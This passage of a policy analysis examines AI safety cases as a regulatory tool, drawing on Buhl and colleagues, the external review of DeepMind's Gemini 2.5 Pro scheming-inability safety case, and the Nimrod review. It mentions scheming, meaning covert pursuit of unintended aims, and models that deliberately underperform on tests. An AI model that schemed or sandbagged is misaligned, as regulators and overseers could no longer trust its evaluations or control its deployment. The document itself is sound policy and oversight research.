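5. Revision keeps pace with AI capabilities.

Buhl and colleagues are more cautious than this. They advise decision-makers not to rely on safety cases until the methods are more robust, and accept that regulators may want to delay using safety cases until they can tell developers what they expect. They also suggest provisional review bodies that would at first only give advice. Requiring a developer to submit a safety case is therefore a different policy from approving a model based on one.

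An example from Buhl and colleagues' paper shows why early safety cases will be weak. Suppose the maximum acceptable risk is a one in ten million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. To be 95% confident of meeting that limit from experience alone, a developer would need about 30 million years of operation without such an event. The developer has to argue indirectly instead, for example that the model is not capable enough to cause a disaster. Buhl and colleagues think developers can already make reasonable arguments of this type, but the arguments will fail once models acquire dangerous abilities. Methods for showing that a capable model is under control or trustworthy are much less developed.

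Feakins and colleagues fault AI safety cases for concentrating on deployment and for weaknesses in their arguments. In one published template, the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough. AI developers also do not yet have an international standard from which to derive safety requirements, as carmakers do.

### What people learn from a poor safety case

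The best evidence for the first premise comes from a safety case that Google DeepMind published for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. It reasoned that a model would have to understand its own situation and hide its actions as well as the most skilled humans can to cause such harm. DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not do both.

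Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week for three months on DeepMind's safety case arguing that its model was incapable of scheming. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues report that the safety case never defined severe harm, and that it covered "internal deployment" without saying whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers considered the test results moderate evidence that the model did badly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked the same abilities in real use.

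The reviewers' most important objection was to DeepMind's assumption that ordinary oversight stops all but the stealthiest people from causing severe harm. They cited a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million computers in 2024, although nobody had hidden anything. Their other main example, a software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012, is weaker because the loss was below their own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm.

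The structure of the safety case helped the reviewers find these problems, because DeepMind wrote down assumptions that a list of test scores would have left out. But DeepMind published it voluntarily, and the reviewers called it unusually explicit. They could not tell whether the company had used it to decide on a release or written it only as research. A company that files a safety case because the law requires one may reveal much less.

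The Nimrod, a British military aircraft, shows how little people can learn from a compulsory safety case. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod Review, which the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave wrote for the British government in 2009, found that the aircraft's recently completed safety case was full of errors and had missed the main dangers. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified when it handed over its work. Haddon-Cave concluded that those involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after more than thirty years of flying, so the work became a paperwork exercise. The independent adviser and the Ministry of Defence failed to catch the errors.

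Buhl and colleagues cite the review as evidence that safety cases need a capable reviewer. They also suggest that the regulator commission a "risk case", in which an outsider argues that the system is dangerous. Haddon-Cave had proposed replacing safety cases with risk cases so that the people writing them would look for problems. Feakins and colleagues point out that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea. Reviewers can still look for dangers without a separate risk case, as DeepMind's reviewers did when they set out to show that the model was unsafe.

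A newer difficulty is that AI tools can help write the safety case itself. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that a good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system, but AI tools can now produce a coherent document without anyone understanding it. They propose that the person who approves a model complete a statement of what they do and do not understand. Tests would check whether that person can explain the safety argument, predict the effects of a change and revise the argument when challenged. They devised such tests but have not yet tried them on real decision-makers.

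### Whether the lessons reach someone who will act

Inside a company, the same people can write a safety case and change the policy behind it. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) proposes that companies commit to writing safety cases at set points in development, choosing protections according to how convincing those cases are, and then updating the policy. A regulator that collected safety cases from every developer could learn more than any single developer. Buhl and colleagues suggest that the regulator could turn methods that worked at the frontier into precise rules for later models of similar ability.

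Secrecy obstructs this exchange. DeepMind clarified one claim before the outside review began and commented on a draft near the end, but the reviewers otherwise worked from published documents. They accept that developers must keep some evidence confidential, and propose that developers disclose its existence, explain its role in the argument and show it to trusted reviewers where possible. That would be enough for the regulator to learn, but less useful to researchers and campaigners who might press a reluctant regulator to act.

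Even a well-informed regulator may lack the power to raise the requirement. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a path in which developers first notify the government of large training runs, later submit a structured argument that a run is acceptably safe, and eventually may need approval before starting a run. Each step gives officials experience for the next. But if each step needs a new law, opponents get several chances to stop the process, and the regulator could remain at the notification stage for decades. A legislature can reduce this risk by granting the later powers in the first law, though that may make the bill harder to pass.

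Developers' own proposals offer some political support. OpenAI's leaders have suggested that companies prove their safeguards adequate whenever a model is about to exceed an agreed capability limit, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report. The limits could change as confidence in safety techniques grows and as human abilities develop. Both reasons would justify raising a limit, so the proposal is clearer about how limits would loosen than about how they would tighten. It also does not specify how the limits would be enforced or what role governments would play.

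### Whether accepted safety cases create resistance

Buhl and colleagues argue that safety cases carry less risk of lock-in than detailed rules. Rules are slow to change and may require developers to keep using outdated methods, while a safety case lets them use whatever methods suit the system. Each major model also needs a new safety case, so a developer loses little when the regulator stops accepting last year's version.

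However, this flexibility applies to what developers put in a safety case, and the regulator's standard for accepting one can still become fixed as developers copy approved cases and organise their work around them. Buhl and colleagues concede that judging safety cases is subjective, which may make it easier for regulators to favour particular companies. They add that regulators who do not have to write rules may come to depend on industry for expertise.

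The law could state that approving one safety case gives nobody a right to the same treatment later. It could also let the regulator make new demands without having to justify each one, as the US nuclear regulator must under its backfit rule. This would make approvals less predictable, and developers might invest less in long-term safety work if they could not tell what the regulator would accept. They could also still lobby. An advisory period avoids more of the problem, since a regulator that has only commented on safety cases has not approved anything that developers can cite.

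### Whether revision can keep up

A duty to show that a system is acceptably safe has an advantage over OSHA's exposure limits because, without being reworded, it requires more from a more dangerous system. The regulator could ask for stronger evidence each year without any change in the law, provided its officials were willing to apply it more strictly.

Company policies have already had trouble keeping up with new models. Pistillo points out that OpenAI's latest public model was GPT-4 when the company published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. By January 2025, OpenAI had released one far more capable model and announced another, and its testing had covered scheming, which the framework did not mention. OpenAI rewrote the framework sixteen months after publishing it, which is quick compared with any government agency in the historical cases, but the framework was outdated before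 then.

Safety cases based on a model's lack of ability become outdated especially quickly. DeepMind's reviewers noted that developers are actively trying to build some of the abilities these cases rely on models not having, such as awareness of their situation, because they make products more useful. They recommended that a safety case state what behaviour would invalidate it. Buhl and colleagues' example allows for a year of improvements from better prompts and tools, after which the developer would have to write a new safety case.

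Frequent renewal requires many reviewers. The DeepMind review took about four person-months for one type of risk and a single round of comments. At the same rate, reviewing a complete safety case that covered five types of risk and needed two rounds would take 40 person-months. A developer that released six models a year would need 20 full-time reviewers, and five such developers would need 100, about as many technical staff as the UK's AI Security Institute had in the figures above. Later reviews might go faster because much would stay the same from one model to the next, but reviewers who looked only at the changes could miss an old mistake.

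### Three ways a weak AI baseline could persist

**Comparison with the previous model.** Buhl and colleagues list comparison with other systems as one possible form of argument. DeepMind already uses a version of it. The company sets a warning level below each critical level of dangerous ability. According to the DeepMind review, the company assumes in the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card that if a model stays below the warning level, models developed before the next regular test will not reach the critical level.

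A chain of such comparisons could grow much faster for AI models than for medical devices. Twelve comparisons take more than forty years at the average interval between a device and its newest predicate. A developer that updated its model every two months would make twelve in two years. If each version were 5% riskier than the last, the final one would be about 80% riskier than the original.

But AI regulators have a remedy that is rarely practical for implants. If the developer keeps the first model, regulators can run the same tests on it and the newest model within days and compare them directly. This would not detect dangers that the tests weren't designed to find, or dangers that arise because people now use the model for riskier work.

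**Exemption of released models.** If a law covered only new models, developers would have some reason to keep old ones in service, as the owners of coal boilers did. The effect should be weaker than it was for boilers, because customers usually want the latest model and developers withdraw old ones to free up computers. A developer could still extend an exemption by giving an old model new tools or further training, much as Duke Energy rebuilt its exempt plants. The law would therefore have to specify which changes end the exemption.

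**Risk estimates and tests from the developer.** German banks underestimated risk when a low estimate reduced the capital they had to hold, and an AI developer has a similar incentive to underestimate risk when its own tests determine whether it may release a model. OpenAI wants to base its proposed capability limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom reports that outsiders cannot verify the company's figures because they come from its internal code. OpenAI's chief scientist also acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning.

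Defaults eventually revealed that the banks' estimates were too low, but a developer's estimate of a catastrophic risk may not be tested until the catastrophe happens. This would leave AI regulators worse off than bank supervisors. Their advantage is that they can test a model themselves if the developer gives them access. DeepMind made its tests public, so others can repeat them. A regulator would also need tests that developers have not seen, and some way to detect a model that deliberately performs badly.

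### Where AI differs from the older cases

| Difference | Why it might help a requirement tighten | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Developers replace models within months | Exemptions and approvals for old models soon matter less | Reviewers have little time for each model |
| Few companies build the most capable models | A small staff can know each developer well | One developer's objections carry more political weight |
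| Hazards change quickly | Gaps in the rule become visible sooner | An unchanged text loses its force within a year or two |
| Nobody can recall released weights | Regulators have a strong reason to demand better proof before release | A mistaken approval is permanent |

The supporters' argument assumes that early mistakes can be corrected, so it is considerably weaker for models with public weights. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. If a regulator approves a model that runs only on the developer's computers and later finds the safety case inadequate, it can order the company to restrict or withdraw the service. If the developer has published the weights, the regulator can stop official sites from distributing them, but existing copies will remain in use. A law could accept weak safety cases for services and still demand stronger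 proof before a developer publishes weights.

Because AI changes quickly, a safety requirement could lose most of its value within two years, whereas most of OSHA's limits have stayed the same for 55. Someone who judged the requirement by the timescales of older regimes might think it too new to assess when it was already badly out of date.

### The alternatives to a weak start

**Waiting for a stronger standard** would avoid setting weak precedents and prevent companies from citing an official approval that means little. Voluntary safety cases would still provide some practice in the meantime, but developers can stop writing them, and the most careless may never start. Buhl and colleagues add that the lack of a convincing method justifies holding back very dangerous models but not delaying the requirement. Applied strictly, their view would turn the requirement into a ban on such models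 until researchers find a convincing method. A regulator would then face great pressure to accept a weak safety case for a valuable product.

Whether to start with a weak requirement depends partly on how much harm it prevents and how it changes the chance of getting a strong one later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weak requirement prevents 10 units of harm a year and a strong one prevents 60. Over ten years, a government can impose the weak one now and try to replace it after three years, or do nothing for three years and then try to adopt the strong one. If the chance of success is 50% either way, the weak start prevents an average of 275 units and waiting prevents 210. The weak start remains better unless it lowers the chance of getting the strong requirement below about 31%. If the weak requirement is only paperwork and prevents no harm, it is worth having only if it makes the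 strong one more likely.

**Requiring disclosure only** would oblige developers to submit safety cases without giving the regulator power to block a release. Buhl and colleagues suggest this as an interim measure, with enforcement powers to follow if evidence of serious risk emerges. The regulator would gain experience without having to approve anything, but it could not make developers fill the gaps it found. Developers might disclose only what the law requires, since companies such as OpenAI already keep their legal and voluntary frameworks separate. Disclosure alone could also become permanent, because those who prefer it would only have to prevent a new law.

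**A provisional requirement with an expiry date** would force legislators to reconsider it. But if the whole requirement expired, a deadlocked legislature would leave developers with no duty at all. The law could instead end only the weak version and name a stricter one to replace it automatically, as the Euro car standards did with their later stages. Nobody can yet specify what technical level AI developers should have to reach in three years, but legislators can schedule a requirement for stronger evidence. For example, developers might submit their own tests for the first two years, and from the third year independent reviewers would have to repeat those tests and add their own. Developers who wanted to avoid this would have to persuade the legislature to change the law. The schedule would still fail if the government had not trained and funded enough reviewers by the third year.
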